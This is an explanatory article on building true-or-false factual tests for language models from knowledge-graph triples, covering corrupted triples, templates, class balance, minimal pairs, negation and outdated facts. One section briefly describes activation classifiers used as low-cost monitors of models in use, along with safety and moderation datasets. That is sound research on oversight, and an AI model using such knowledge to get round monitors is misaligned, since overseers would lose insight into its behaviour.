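# True-or-false factual tests for language models built from knowledge-graph triples

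## What a true-or-false factual probe is

A true-or-false factual probe tests how well a language model can tell facts from falsehoods. Researchers take facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in a fixed three-part form. They turn each fact into a true sentence, change one part of it to get a false sentence, and ask the model about both.

The best-known public knowledge graph is Wikidata, which volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted about 112 million items and 788 million facts in a copy with data up to September 2024. DBpedia and YAGO are smaller general-purpose graphs. Other graphs cover a single field, as UMLS does for medicine.

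A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). Here Barack Obama is the head, "born in" is the relation and Hawaii is the tail. Many papers call these the subject, property and object. The database is a graph because you can draw each person, place or thing as a dot and each triple as an arrow from head to tail, labeled with the relation. The arrow's direction matters because swapping the head and tail can change the meaning.

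A language model contains no such table. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Anything the model then gets right about Obama without documents, search or other tools must come from these weights. This is its parametric knowledge, which the probe is designed to test. Researchers can't read a birthplace directly from the weights, so they ask the model questions.

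### One triple, worked through

*Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a common example in this literature, the triple linking Barack Obama to his birthplace, Hawaii. Each relation has a sentence template with two gaps, here "{head} was born in {tail}". Filling the gaps gives the true statement "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii". Replacing Hawaii with another entity from the graph, Chicago, gives a false statement that differs only in the fact being tested. The model then judges whether each statement is true or false in a separate question.

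A model that has learned the fact should answer "true" for Hawaii and "false" for Chicago, and score two out of two. A model that has only learned that Obama's name often appears near both places may well answer "true" twice and score one, the same as a model that answers "true" to everything.

*KGQuiz* (Bai, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure. A triple (h, r, t) from the graph is the positive, labelled "true". Replacing t with a different entity t′ gives the negative (h, r, t′), labelled "false". The model answers both as questions, and its score is accuracy, the share of right answers. Bai, Tan and colleagues built 10,000 such items from each of three graphs. If a test has equal numbers of positives and negatives, random guessing scores 50% on average.

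### Where the false partners came from

Altering a true triple to make a false one is a method older than chat models. It comes from work on completing knowledge graphs, which are missing many facts. A person's entry may list a birthplace but no nationality, for example. Around 2011, researchers began training small neural networks to predict the missing facts from those already in the graph. But as *CoDEx* (2020) explains, a graph contains only positive statements, and a triple missing from it may be either false or true but never entered.

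In *Learning Structured Embeddings of Knowledge Bases* (2011), Bordes, Weston and colleagues altered real triples to create ones to treat as false. Their training loop picks a real triple at random, replaces its head or tail with a random entity, and compares the network's scores for the two triples. If the real triple does not score better by a set margin, the loop adjusts the network.

Two years later, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues used the same technique to train TransE in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. Their spoiled triplets, which they called "corrupted triplets", were training triplets with either the head or the tail, but not both, replaced by a random entity. TransE represents every entity and relation as a list of numbers. Training adjusts these lists so that adding the relation to the head gives a result close to the tail (h + r ≈ t) for the original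 triplets and far from it for the corrupted ones.

They also used corrupted triples for testing. They replaced the head of each test triple with every entity in the dataset in turn, sorted the results by score, and recorded the correct entity's rank, then did the same for the tail. Some of the corrupted triples were true, a problem the method still has. To reduce it, they dropped from the ranking any corrupted triples that already appeared elsewhere in the dataset, but true triples missing from the dataset remained.

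*Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion* (2013), by Socher, Chen and colleagues, tests whether a system can classify a triple as true or false. This task, which later authors call triple classification, is simpler than ranking many candidates. For each correct test triple, the researchers made an incorrect one by switching an entity, so half the test triples were true and half were false. For example, they changed (Pablo Picasso, nationality, Spain) to (Pablo Picasso, nationality, United States). On Freebase, a general knowledge graph, they allowed a replacement only if it had already appeared in that position, which prevents "Van Gogh" from being used as a nationality. The network gives each triple a score, and a cut-off for each relation, chosen on separate data, determines whether the triple is classified as true or false. Their best network classified 90.0%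 of triples correctly on Freebase and 86.2% on WordNet, a database of word meanings.

The modern factual probe is almost the same test, with a sentence in place of the triple and a language model in place of the network. But the earlier test measured how well the network could infer unseen facts from the facts in its training set, as one might guess that somebody born in London is British. Socher and colleagues therefore removed place of birth, spouse, parents and three other relations from the Freebase test, because the rest of the graph gives too little evidence to infer them. A language model may have read where Obama was born, so these relations are good tests of the facts it has stored.

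### Fill-in-the-blank tests and the move to questions

Research on language models started with a different kind of test, which had no false statements. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA (Language Model Analysis) in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. LAMA gives a model sentences to complete, such as "Dante was born in ___". They define a model as knowing the fact if it can predict the missing object, here Florence. They wrote one template by hand for each relation. The largest part of the test covered 41 Wikidata relations with at most 1,000 facts each, and a model had to rank the right word against a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 words.

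BERT-large, a Google model and the strongest that Petroni and colleagues tested, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of these Wikidata facts. Its accuracy was 74.5% on relations that pair each head with one tail and each tail with one head, such as "capital of", but 24.3% on relations where both sides can have several partners. The researchers treat such figures as a lower bound, because a different template sometimes produced a correct answer where the first had failed.

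Some of the misses came from the test's format, whose limits *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) describes. The answer has to be a single token, meaning one unit of the model's vocabulary, and models split words differently. One version of BERT stores "Togo" whole and another splits it in two, so only the first can be tested on a question with that answer. A model that completes "Germany shares a border with" with "Denmark" is marked wrong if the listed answer is Poland. The test also needs a model trained to fill in masked words, which excludes the GPT family and most of the models people use today.

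A true-or-false question avoids the token problem and the masking problem because the question already contains the tail, which can be any length. It also avoids marking Denmark wrong, unless Denmark is used as the supposedly false replacement. *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of this field by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, describes a fairly early use of true and false pairs, a 2020 study in which Bouraoui and co-authors built a dataset of them for BERT. BERT cannot take instructions, so the team first had to train it further to sort true pairs from false ones. This makes it hard to say how much of the result reflects what BERT had learned before the extra training.

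Chat models removed that step. In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) took facts and templates from LAMA and its biomedical counterpart and replaced objects at random to make false statements. They tested ChatGPT and seven open models on equal numbers of true and false items. *KGQuiz* used much the same method that year. Liu and colleagues present their way of making false statements as a technique from the older field of knowledge graph completion. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026), a study of how to verify knowledge graphs, still makes its true and false triples from FB15k, a subset of Freebase that Bordes and colleagues compiled in 2013.

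### Why researchers chose this format

Labelling the statements takes almost no human work because nobody has to read them. A sentence is labelled "true" if its triple is in the table and "false" if someone has altered the triple. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, produced 1.15 million labelled statements from Wikidata triples with 37 hand-written templates. Liu and colleagues worked from a graph of more than 10 million facts and had fewer than 1,000 templates to check. Park and colleagues built a test of 20,000 statements from only 500 triples by altering each triple in four ways and having a language model write the original and all four altered versions in eight languages.

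True-or-false replies are also easy to grade, because they avoid most of the problems that short-answer and fill-in questions cause. When Luo and colleagues asked for short answers, some replies were long and included explanations, so requiring an exact match would have marked good replies wrong. They instead checked whether either the reply or the reference answer contained the other. For their fill-in questions, Bai and colleagues used a second model to measure how close in meaning each reply was to the right answer, and had to choose a threshold for accepting it.

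Each label is only as accurate as the table it comes from. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* warns that a triple's absence from a graph does not prove it false. This hardly matters for Obama and Chicago, because a person has only one birthplace, but it matters a good deal for a relation such as "speaks the language", because a person can speak several languages and the graph may not list them all.

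### Two things called a probe

The word "probe" has two meanings in research on language models that are easy to confuse because both kinds of work use the same pairs of sentences. In the LAMA tradition, a probe is a set of questions, and the model's answers are the evidence. In interpretability research, which studies the inside of models, a probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. "Activation classifier" is a clearer name for this second kind. Wu and Wei trace the idea to work by Alain and Bengio and treat such classifiers as a low-compute way to monitor models in use.

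Their study includes a pair of statements that would work well as a factual probe: Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true), and he served in the United States Marine Corps (false). But in this part of the work, they never ask the model whether a statement is true. Instead, the model reads the statement and a classifier reads the model's activations. The classifier learns from up to a million labelled examples to score false statements higher than true ones. They tested seven sizes of one model family. With the full million examples, the classifier scored a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one about 82% of the time for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. This is evidence that the activations contain information about truth and that a trained classifier can extract it, but it doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly if asked.

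For another dataset, Wu and Wei do ask a model whether each statement is true. They wanted only facts that a model had already learned, so they kept a pair only if a small Qwen model answered yes to the true statement and no to the false one. They used this factual probe to select data for building activation classifiers. About one pair in eight passed, fewer than the one in four expected from random answers, so it is doubtful that the small model had learned every fact they kept. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) applies a similar filter to true and false pairs before intervening on the model's internal workings.

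Liu and colleagues also combine the methods. Asking a large model about more than 10 million facts one at a time takes a lot of computation, so they asked about a sample and trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether it would reply "true", "false" or "I don't know". They then used the classifier's predictions in place of the model's answers for the rest of the graph. Unlike an activation classifier for truth, this one predicts the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct, so the resulting score estimates how the model would have done on the factual probe.

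## Choosing the facts and wording them as statements

A knowledge graph holds far more triples than a test can use, and many of them would make poor test items. Before writing any false statements, a builder has to choose relations and subjects, check whether each fact still holds, and decide how to word it. Truth, Wu and Wei's dataset of true and false statements, is a good example because they list all their templates and describe their filters.

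Their facts come from Wikidata5M, a smaller graph built from a July 2019 copy of Wikidata and introduced in *KEPLER* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2019). Wang's team kept an entity only if it had an English Wikipedia page whose opening section had at least five words, and a triple only if both its head and tail entities met that requirement. That left 4,594,485 entities, 822 relations and 20,624,575 triples. A third of the entities are people, about 8% are species or other biological groups, and 2.6% are Wikipedia list pages, which are odd subjects for factual questions.

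### Relations with one right answer

Swapping the tail of a true triple is sure to make a false statement only if the relation is single-valued, meaning that each head has one correct tail. Place of birth is single-valued, but "speaks the language" is many-valued, so the new tail could also be correct.

Replacing a triple's tail makes a false statement only if the new tail is not true in the world for that head and relation, but the test builder can check only the tails that the graph lists. This check is enough for a single-valued relation, which has only one true tail, so once the graph gives Hawaii as Obama's birthplace, every other birthplace is false. A many-valued relation may have true tails that the graph omits, so a replacement the graph doesn't list can still make a true statement.

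Kalo and Fichtel (2022) use the example of Natalie Portman in *KAMEL*, a short-answer test built from Wikidata. Her listed languages are English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. If a test builder tries to make a false statement by replacing Hebrew with Japanese in one of her triples, the statement will still be true. Checking her other triples would catch this mistake, but not if Wikidata's volunteers had entered only Hebrew.

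For this reason, Wu and Wei picked 38 relations that they describe as near one-to-one. One-to-one is stricter than the method needs, since it also rules out two heads sharing a tail. Luo and colleagues mark "capital" as 1-1 and place of birth as N-1 (many heads, one tail), and swapping the tail is equally safe for both. It is less safe for relations they mark N-M, such as "shares border with", because the new tail may also be correct. They replaced tails at random for these relations too, stating that they assumed the graph was complete.

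Wu and Wei dropped one of their 38 relations because they could assign a false tail to only 758 of its 1,657 subjects. A few of the templates show that the remaining 37 are further from one-to-one than "near one-to-one" suggests.

| Template in Truth | True tails for one head | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The father of {head} is {tail} | One | Very little |
| {head} was born in {tail} | One place, at several scales | "United States" is also true of someone born in Hawaii |
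| {head} is married to {tail} | Usually one at a time | The graph may list a former spouse |
| {head} is a citizen of {tail} | One or more | The replacement may be a second citizenship |
| {head} speaks the language {tail} | Often several | The replacement may be another language the person speaks |

Albert Einstein, for instance, became a Swiss citizen in 1901 and kept that citizenship when he became an American citizen in 1940. More than a dozen of the 37 relations also allow more than one correct answer, since a film can have two directors, a book two authors and a song two composers. The risk that a statement labelled false is actually true depends on the replacement. Truth takes its false tails from other subjects of the same relation, so for "speaks the language" the replacement may well be a language that many people speak.

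A builder could keep only the strictly single-valued relations, but the test would be mostly about births, deaths and parents. A milder remedy is to drop every head with two or more listed tails. This removes Portman but not a person whose second language nobody entered.

Some relations are unsuitable for other reasons. Kalo and Fichtel started with 1,493 Wikidata relations and ended with 234. The relations they removed by hand included those about Wikidata's own bookkeeping, those that cover very general concepts, and those that make little sense without the extra details Wikidata attaches to them. They also removed relations for measurements that can come in several units, because "the length is 40" has no definite truth value without a unit. They reduced all dates to years.

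### Famous subjects and obscure ones

Most entities in a large graph are obscure, so a builder who picks head entities at random will mostly ask about people and places that few readers have heard of. For KAMEL, Kalo and Fichtel drew 1,400 queries at random for each of 234 relations. They note that many of the resulting facts concern unknown entities, although every entity has a Wikipedia article. Answers in the older LAMA test are single words, so the places among them are often countries or large, well-known cities, while KAMEL's include villages.

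Kalo and Fichtel's best result was 52.9% on LAMA but 17.6% on KAMEL, measured by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. Fame explains only part of the gap, because KAMEL also has longer answers, numbers and questions with several answers. Still, anyone who saw only the LAMA score would badly overestimate how much of Wikidata these models could reproduce.

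Both sampling methods are legitimate, but they measure different things. A random sample estimates what share of the graph's facts a model can judge correctly, while a sample weighted towards famous subjects is probably closer to what people ask about. Some researchers deliberately choose obscure subjects. Luo and colleagues mention a dataset for which Mallen and co-authors chose Wikidata facts about rarely clicked entities to test how well models retain them.

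Wu and Wei worried that their sample would fill with famous entities the models had already seen, so they divided the subjects into ten equal bands by fame (deciles) and sampled from each. Drawing the same number of subjects from every band guarantees the mix that a random draw would give only on average. The bands also make it possible to report a score for each level of fame. A model could be nearly perfect on the most famous band and guessing on the least famous, and a single accuracy figure would not show this.

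Wu and Wei also took at most 30,000 subjects per relation, so that common relations would not far outnumber rare ones. This produced 1,151,844 statements, or 575,922 pairs. The average is about 15,600 pairs per relation, roughly half the cap, so many relations must have had far fewer than 30,000 usable subjects. Because they built Truth to train activation classifiers, Wu and Wei put all of a relation's statements in either the training set or a fixed test set of 36,000 statements. A factual probe doesn't need this split because it involves no training.

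A fame band can only represent the pool of entities it is drawn from. Wu and Wei leave out 1,928,258 entities that lack a reliable name, a number equal to about two fifths of Wikidata5M, and Wikidata5M already excludes everything without a Wikipedia page. A model may still have had no chance to read a given fact, because Wikidata5M requires a page for each entity but not a sentence that states the triple. Kalo and Fichtel used software that matches Wikidata triples to passages of English Wikipedia and filters out passages that do not support the triple, so a model that fails on one of their facts has probably at least had the chance to learn it.

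In some triples, the head contains the answer, as in (Kenya national rugby league team, sport, rugby league). Kalo and Fichtel drop a triple if the whole tail appears as a run of words inside the head. Wu and Wei drop it if the head and tail share any word, so their rule would also remove (irrational number, opposite of, rational number), which Kalo and Fichtel keep.

Neither rule catches hints that don't repeat a word. One of the pairs printed from Truth is about the original language of the film *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar*, whose title is in Hindi, and the right answer is Hindi. Another gives "Gen'ichi" as the given name of Genichi Kawakami, a difference of one apostrophe. Wu and Wei later found that spelling gives away answers for this relation, but kept the relation. LAMA-UHN, a revised version of LAMA, partly addresses the problem by removing facts that a person's name makes easy to guess,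 such as nationality.

### Facts that have stopped being true

Another example pair from Truth concerns Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson, the singer Katy Perry. The statement labelled true says she is married to Russell Edward Brand, the comedian, and the one labelled false says she is married to Mitzi Green. Perry and Brand married in 2010 and divorced in 2012, so both statements are false, and a model that answers "false" to both scores one out of two.

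The divorce came seven years before the copy of Wikidata used for this dataset, so the fact was already out of date when the copy was made. Converting the entry to a triple removed its dates. Wikidata attaches details called qualifiers to its facts. The actor George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst, for example, has a start time of 1960, an end time of 1965 and divorce as the cause of its end. Wikidata's help pages tell editors to keep values that were once correct and mark them with start and end times, because the rank "deprecated" is for errors. A bare triple has no place for a date, so it records a former husband in the same way as a current one.

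Taking only Wikidata's highest-ranked facts can still leave outdated ones. Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikidata's software, defines "truthy" statements as those that editors have marked as preferred or, if there are none, those with normal rank, in either case without qualifiers. A former spouse drops out if the person remarries and an editor marks the new spouse as preferred, but if the person divorces and does not remarry, the old marriage may still be the best-ranked statement.

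The surest remedy is to read the qualifiers and drop every triple with an end time. A builder who has only bare triples can change the wording instead. Statements with "was born in" or "served in" stay true, but Truth also uses the present tense for marriage, party membership, record labels and ownership, all of which can end. Changing the template to "has been married to" would make the statement about Perry and Brand true again, but it would also make the relation many-valued, since the true tails would include everyone a person has ever married. Adding a date, as in "was married to Russell Brand in 2011", keeps the statement true and the relation single-valued, but judging it then requires knowing when the marriage took place as well as whom she married.

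Other facts change after the test is built. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality tests and found that a considerable portion of their items were outdated. Outdated items do the most harm in comparisons between older and newer models. If a company has been sold since the test was built, a model trained before the sale gains a point that a model trained on more recent text loses. The study ran mainly smaller open models, but the number of outdated items in a test does not depend on the model being tested.

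### Templates and model-written sentences

A test builder could skip the wording and show the model the bare triple. Ieng, Sahri and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms using Mistral-7B, a small open model, in their paper on *OMNIA*, a system for filling gaps in knowledge graphs. When the model had no examples or retrieved facts, sentences gave a higher F1 on a dataset drawn from Wikidata (0.68 against 0.62), but triples gave a higher F1 on one drawn from WordNet (0.74 against 0.63). Entities in the WordNet data have code-like names such as "pistacia.n.01", which turn into strange sentences. The model rejected a false triple that placed this entity in the plant family Theophrastaceae, but accepted the sentence made from it, "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree".

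Sentences therefore suit a Wikidata-based test, and the builder has to decide who writes them. Wu and Wei wrote their 37 templates by hand, one per relation. Kalo and Fichtel wrote 234 short questions in the same way, guided by Wikidata's descriptions of its relations. One person can check 37 templates in a few minutes, but not a million sentences.

A bad template, though, puts the same flaw in every statement made from it. For the medical relation "may be prevented by", Luo and colleagues list the template "[X] treats [Y]", which confuses prevention with treatment. The template "{head} follows {tail}" in Truth is about order in a series, such as one album coming after another, but with two people's names filled in, it could also mean that the first is a disciple of the second. The choice of names matters too. A model may correctly judge a statement about Katy Perry's marriage but misjudge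 the same statement when it uses her birth name, Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson.

Using a single wording also makes the score depend partly on luck. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) measured this effect in *What Matters in Learning Facts in Language Models?* They wrote five templates for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and had people remove poor results, which left 4,100 templates. They then ran a fill-in test many times, each time with a different random choice of wordings. Llama3-8B, an open model, had an average accuracy of 34%, but its best and worst runs were 29 percentage points apart. When four solved examples in the same template preceded each question, its accuracy rose to 73% and the gap shrank to about two points. Some errors in a test with one template and no examples therefore occur because the model fails to recognize what kind of answer the sentence calls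 for, not because it lacks the knowledge. The effect may be smaller for true-or-false questions, which make the kind of answer clear, but these figures don't show whether it is.

Writing templates by hand takes effort, and some researchers have tried to collect them from existing text instead. Zhao and colleagues found that templates collected this way may not express the relation at all. For example, one earlier dataset includes "[X] to meet [Y]" as a wording for where somebody worked.

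Builders can also save effort by having a language model turn each triple into a sentence. Luo and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to describe each triple as accurately as possible, and compared the results with template sentences for the same facts. On one set of biographical facts, ChatGPT did about equally well on both, with 77% of its definite answers right. On medical facts, though, its F1 score fell from 68 with templates to 55 with GPT-3.5's sentences, while on biological facts the F1 score of the open model FLAN-T5-XL rose from 35 to 50. Neither method consistently produces easier statements, and the choice between them can change how models rank.

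Luo and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5's sentences were valid by measuring their similarity to the template sentences, and got scores of around 90 out of 100. This is weak evidence, because a measure of overall similarity can easily miss a single word that makes a sentence false. For example, "Obama was born in Chicago" is very similar to "Obama was born in Hawaii".

Ieng and colleagues checked directly for changes of meaning by giving a model 500 triples and a simple prompt to turn each into a sentence. The model kept the meaning of 462 and changed the other 38, or about 8%. The changes followed a pattern, because models tend to rewrite a false triple as a sentence that looks valid. Given (Barack Obama, born in, Chicago), for example, a model might write that Obama was not born in Chicago, or that he lived there. Either sentence would be true but labelled "false" in the test.

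The second prompt told the model to transform the triple whether or not it was valid, and not to rephrase false facts or use negatives. With this prompt, the model kept the meaning of all 500 triples, a large improvement for a few lines of instruction. The prompt is worth copying for anyone who uses a model for this job. However, the result comes from one dataset, and 500 triples without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a set with as many false statements as Truth has would contain about 3,500 bad ones, which would be hard to notice.

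Zhao and colleagues' method avoids most of this risk. Their model paraphrased templates and was given no particular facts, so it had no false statements to correct. The 4,100 paraphrased templates were also few enough for people to read in full, unlike the roughly 6.5 million finished prompts.

### One template for both statements

A true statement and its false partner need the same wording apart from the tail, however the builder obtains that wording. Suppose the true statement is "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and the false one is "Chicago is the city from which Barack Obama originally hails". A model that accepts the first and rejects the second may know where Obama was born, but it may also be more inclined to accept short, common phrasings. With a shared template, only the tail differs, so any difference between the two answers has to come from the tail.

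When a model writes the sentences one triple at a time, it may also word false triples a little differently from true ones, perhaps more stiffly or with more detail, even if every sentence keeps its meaning. A tested model could then score higher by picking up on style. A simple safeguard is to have the writing model produce a sentence for the true triple only, and then have a program replace the tail to make the false version.

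Statements built from a shared template can still differ in style, because their tails may be worded inconsistently. In Truth, the true statement about *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* ends "is Hindi", while its false partner ends "is Korean language". The false one is worse English, and a model might score it lower for that reason alone. Using one form for all language names would fix this case.

Templates can also favour particular tails. Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject of their prompts with meaningless text and looked at what BERT models predicted. For the relation "instance of", the models gave "science" an average probability of 8% across all templates, but 53% with "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". With that template, a statement with "science" as its tail would have an advantage whether or not it was true, even if its partner used the same template.

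## Why false statements are needed, and why the tail is replaced

If a test contains only true statements from a knowledge graph, a model that has learned every fact scores 100%, but so does a model that always answers "true". Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for adding false statements. When half the statements are false, the model that always answers "true" scores 50%, while the model that has learned the facts still scores 100%.

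The share of true statements that a model calls true is its hit rate, H. The share of false statements that it calls true is its false-alarm rate, F. If a fraction p of the statements is true, then

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

A model that always answers "true" has H = F = 1, so its accuracy is simply p. With equal numbers of true and false statements, p is one half and the formula becomes

accuracy = 1/2 + (H − F)/2.

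A model can then beat 50% only by calling true statements true more often than it calls false ones true. If it becomes more likely to say "true" in general, raising H and F by the same amount, its accuracy doesn't change.

The same problem arises in reverse when most statements are false. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) uses claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. Because fact-checkers mostly look into false claims, 90% of the collection was false. The paper cuts the collection down to equal numbers of true and false claims for most years, but its 2024 set has only 30 true claims out of 500, so a model that calls every claim in that set false is right 94% of the time.

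When a test has several false triples for each true one, a system can score well by always answering "false". *Logic Rules Powered Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019), a study of systems that predict missing facts, used ten false triples for each true one in its test, so answering "false" every time would be right in 10 cases out of 11. One of its scores for a system called TransH is 0.9091, which is 10/11 to four decimal places. A score like that is no evidence that a system can tell true triples from false ones.

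### What a matched pair rules out

Including equal numbers of true and false statements stops a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. If the true statements were about presidents and film stars and the false ones about village councillors, a model could score 100% by answering "true" whenever it recognized the name, without knowing any of the facts. This is a realistic worry because models tend to know more about famous subjects. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), popularity strongly predicted whether a model could recall a fact, with a large gap between the most and least popular quarters of the test.

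The statements "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" differ only in the tail. A rule based only on the name gives both the same verdict, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so it scores exactly 50% over a set of such pairs. The same is true of any rule that uses only the head, the relation and the template, in any combination. For example, "short, plain sentences are usually true" gets one statement right in each pair, and so does "questions about birthplaces are hard, so say false".

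You can also see this as a subtraction. Treat the model's inclination to answer "true" as a sum of four parts:

S(h, r, t) = a(h) + b(r) + c(t) + m(h, r, t).

Here a(h) is the effect of a familiar head, b(r) the effect of the relation and its template, c(t) the effect of the tail taken alone, and m(h, r, t) the effect of this tail going with this head in this relation. Subtracting the false statement from the true one gives

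S(h, r, t) − S(h, r, t′) = [c(t) − c(t′)] + [m(h, r, t) − m(h, r, t′)].

The parts for the head and the relation cancel, leaving the link between head and tail and any clue from the tail alone. A real model may not simply add up its evidence, but the 50% argument doesn't require it to.

Fame can still affect the score, because models have learned more about famous heads and will get more of those pairs right. A model that rates every statement about an obscure person as unlikely will answer "false" twice, even if it rates the right birthplace slightly higher. But familiarity with the head cannot by itself explain why a model answers "true" to one statement of a pair and "false" to the other.

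A model can give different verdicts on the true and false statements without having learned the relation. If Obama's name often appeared near "Hawaii" in its training text and rarely near "Lisbon", the model could tell the true birthplace from the false one by association alone. Chicago is a better replacement than Lisbon because Obama's name often appears near it too.

Wu and Wei call such pairs minimal pairs, and they built five other datasets in the same way, on subjects such as harmful requests and content moderation. In the moderation set, the two members of a pair share the same content and differ only in the policy clause it might violate. They used this design because a classifier that only counts words could predict the labels in many publicly available safety datasets.

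### Replacing the head or the relation

A builder could make the false partner in other ways, and each keeps different parts of the original statement.

| What the builder changes | A false partner for "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" | What still matches |
|---|---|---|
| The tail | Barack Obama was born in Chicago | Head, relation and template |
| The head | Natalie Portman was born in Hawaii | Relation, template and tail |
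| The relation | Barack Obama is married to Hawaii | Head and tail |
| Nothing, but adds "not" | Barack Obama was not born in Hawaii | Head, relation and tail |
| The whole sentence, using a language model | Barack Obama grew up in Chicago, the city of his birth | Usually only the head |

Replacing the head instead of the tail has one advantage. Both statements end in "Hawaii", so the tail can't reveal which one is true. But the two statements now have different heads, and one may be much more familiar to the model than the other. Heads in a large graph range from Obama to people with a five-word encyclopedia entry, whereas the tails of a relation such as citizenship are a couple of hundred countries that appear in every model's training data. If the new head doesn't appear in that data, the model may answer "false" because the name is unfamiliar, and the test will mark the answer correct.

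Replacing the head also produces many true statements. Suppose 30% of the people in the graph are US citizens. If a builder replaces Obama in "Barack Obama is a citizen of the United States" with a random person from the graph, the new statement is true about 30% of the time. If half the statements in a test are labeled "false" and were made this way, 15% of all the labels are wrong, and a model that knew every fact would score 85%. Checking the new statements against the graph removes only the true ones that the graph contains. Replacing the tail with another country produces a true statement only if the person is also a citizen of that country.

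Some researchers replace the relation. Liu and colleagues do so for some of their false statements, choosing an entity or a relation at random. *Defeats GAN* (2019) replaces relations to train systems that complete knowledge graphs. Some of these systems store more numbers for each relation than for each entity, and the researchers argued that the relation numbers need thorough training too.

Replacing the relation at random often produces nonsense. A model can reject "Barack Obama is married to Hawaii" just because Hawaii is not a person. Using only relations between people and places avoids this, but the new statement may then be true, as with "Barack Obama lived in Hawaii". Replacing the relation also changes the template, so the difficulty of the relation and the style of the sentence no longer cancel when true and false statements are compared.

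Relation swaps are useful because the head and tail stay the same, so a model can't tell the true statement from the false one by how often the two names appear together. If a film's director did not write its music, "was directed by" and "had its music composed by" make a good pair for testing whether a model knows what the person did. Such pairs take more care to find than tail swaps, and they are useful as a supplement, not as a whole test.

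### Adding "not"

An advantage of negation is that it always turns a true statement into a false one, even when the graph is incomplete. "Natalie Portman does not speak Hebrew" is false even if the graph lists none of her other languages. Negation therefore works for many-valued relations, where tail swaps are risky.

If every false statement contains "not" and no true one does, a model can score 100% by answering "false" whenever it sees the word. Using "not" in true statements as well fixes this. In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues use four statements per fact: Germany is a member of NATO (true), Germany is a member of OPEC (false), Germany is not a member of NATO (false) and Germany is not a member of OPEC (true). The word "not" then no longer indicates whether a statement is true. But OPEC is a replacement tail, so the builder still has to choose a good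 tail.

A model that gets a negated statement wrong may not know the fact, or it may know the fact and mishandle the "not". Work on older models suggests that mishandling the "not" was common. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted negations by hand into the templates and questions of LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test, and compared the words that models ranked first with and without them. For a fact such as a birthplace, the two answers should never be the same. On Wikidata relations where many heads share a tail, BERT-large gave the same first answer 45% of the time, and the larger version of ELMo, an earlier model, did so 89% of the time. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

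They also trained a smaller BERT from scratch on artificial sentences about 200 invented subjects. Half the sentences were negative. The model got about 90% of its training sentences right, but only about 20% of new ones. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. So this kind of network can learn how "not" changes a statement, but it had not learned this from filling in missing words.

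Singh and colleagues looked for the cause by training classifiers on the activations of similar models. One classifier could tell from RoBERTa's activations whether a sentence contained "not" about 98% of the time, so the activations encoded the word's presence. They then trained another classifier to separate true from false statements, using 1,000 examples without negation. It was right on 78% of new statements without "not" but on only 26% of those with it. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier usually labeled negated statements as if the "not" were absent.

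Those models are several generations old, but newer ones have the same difficulty. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 examples from pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the eight models they tested had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. On the short factual questions, which are closest to a factual probe, the rates were 45% and 34%.

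The six open models in the study repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident of them. In a factual test, negation would then cause the most trouble on the facts that a model has learned best. However, Yoon and colleagues asked for answers rather than true-or-false verdicts, and people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Current models may well reject the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" more reliably than they answer such questions. The experiment gives good reason to keep negation out of a test of stored facts, but it doesn't measure how much negation would distort a true-or-false score.

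A builder who still wants negated statements might ask a language model to write the true ones. Arnaout and Razniewski (2023), in *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?*, tested the May 2023 version of ChatGPT on 50 subjects. They judged 60% of its statements correct with no examples in the prompt and 66% with three. A method that used facts about similar entities in a graph reached 75%, and paid human writers reached 69%. Some of the failures had a negative form but a positive meaning, such as "Lebanon isn't devoid of historical sites". Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone would have to check their statements to confirm this.

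### Letting a language model write the falsehood

A language model can also write the false statement from scratch, without using "not". These statements may be more believable than random swaps, since the model can pick a detail that suits the subject. But their wording can also differ from that of the true statements, and a tested model may respond to that difference rather than to the facts.

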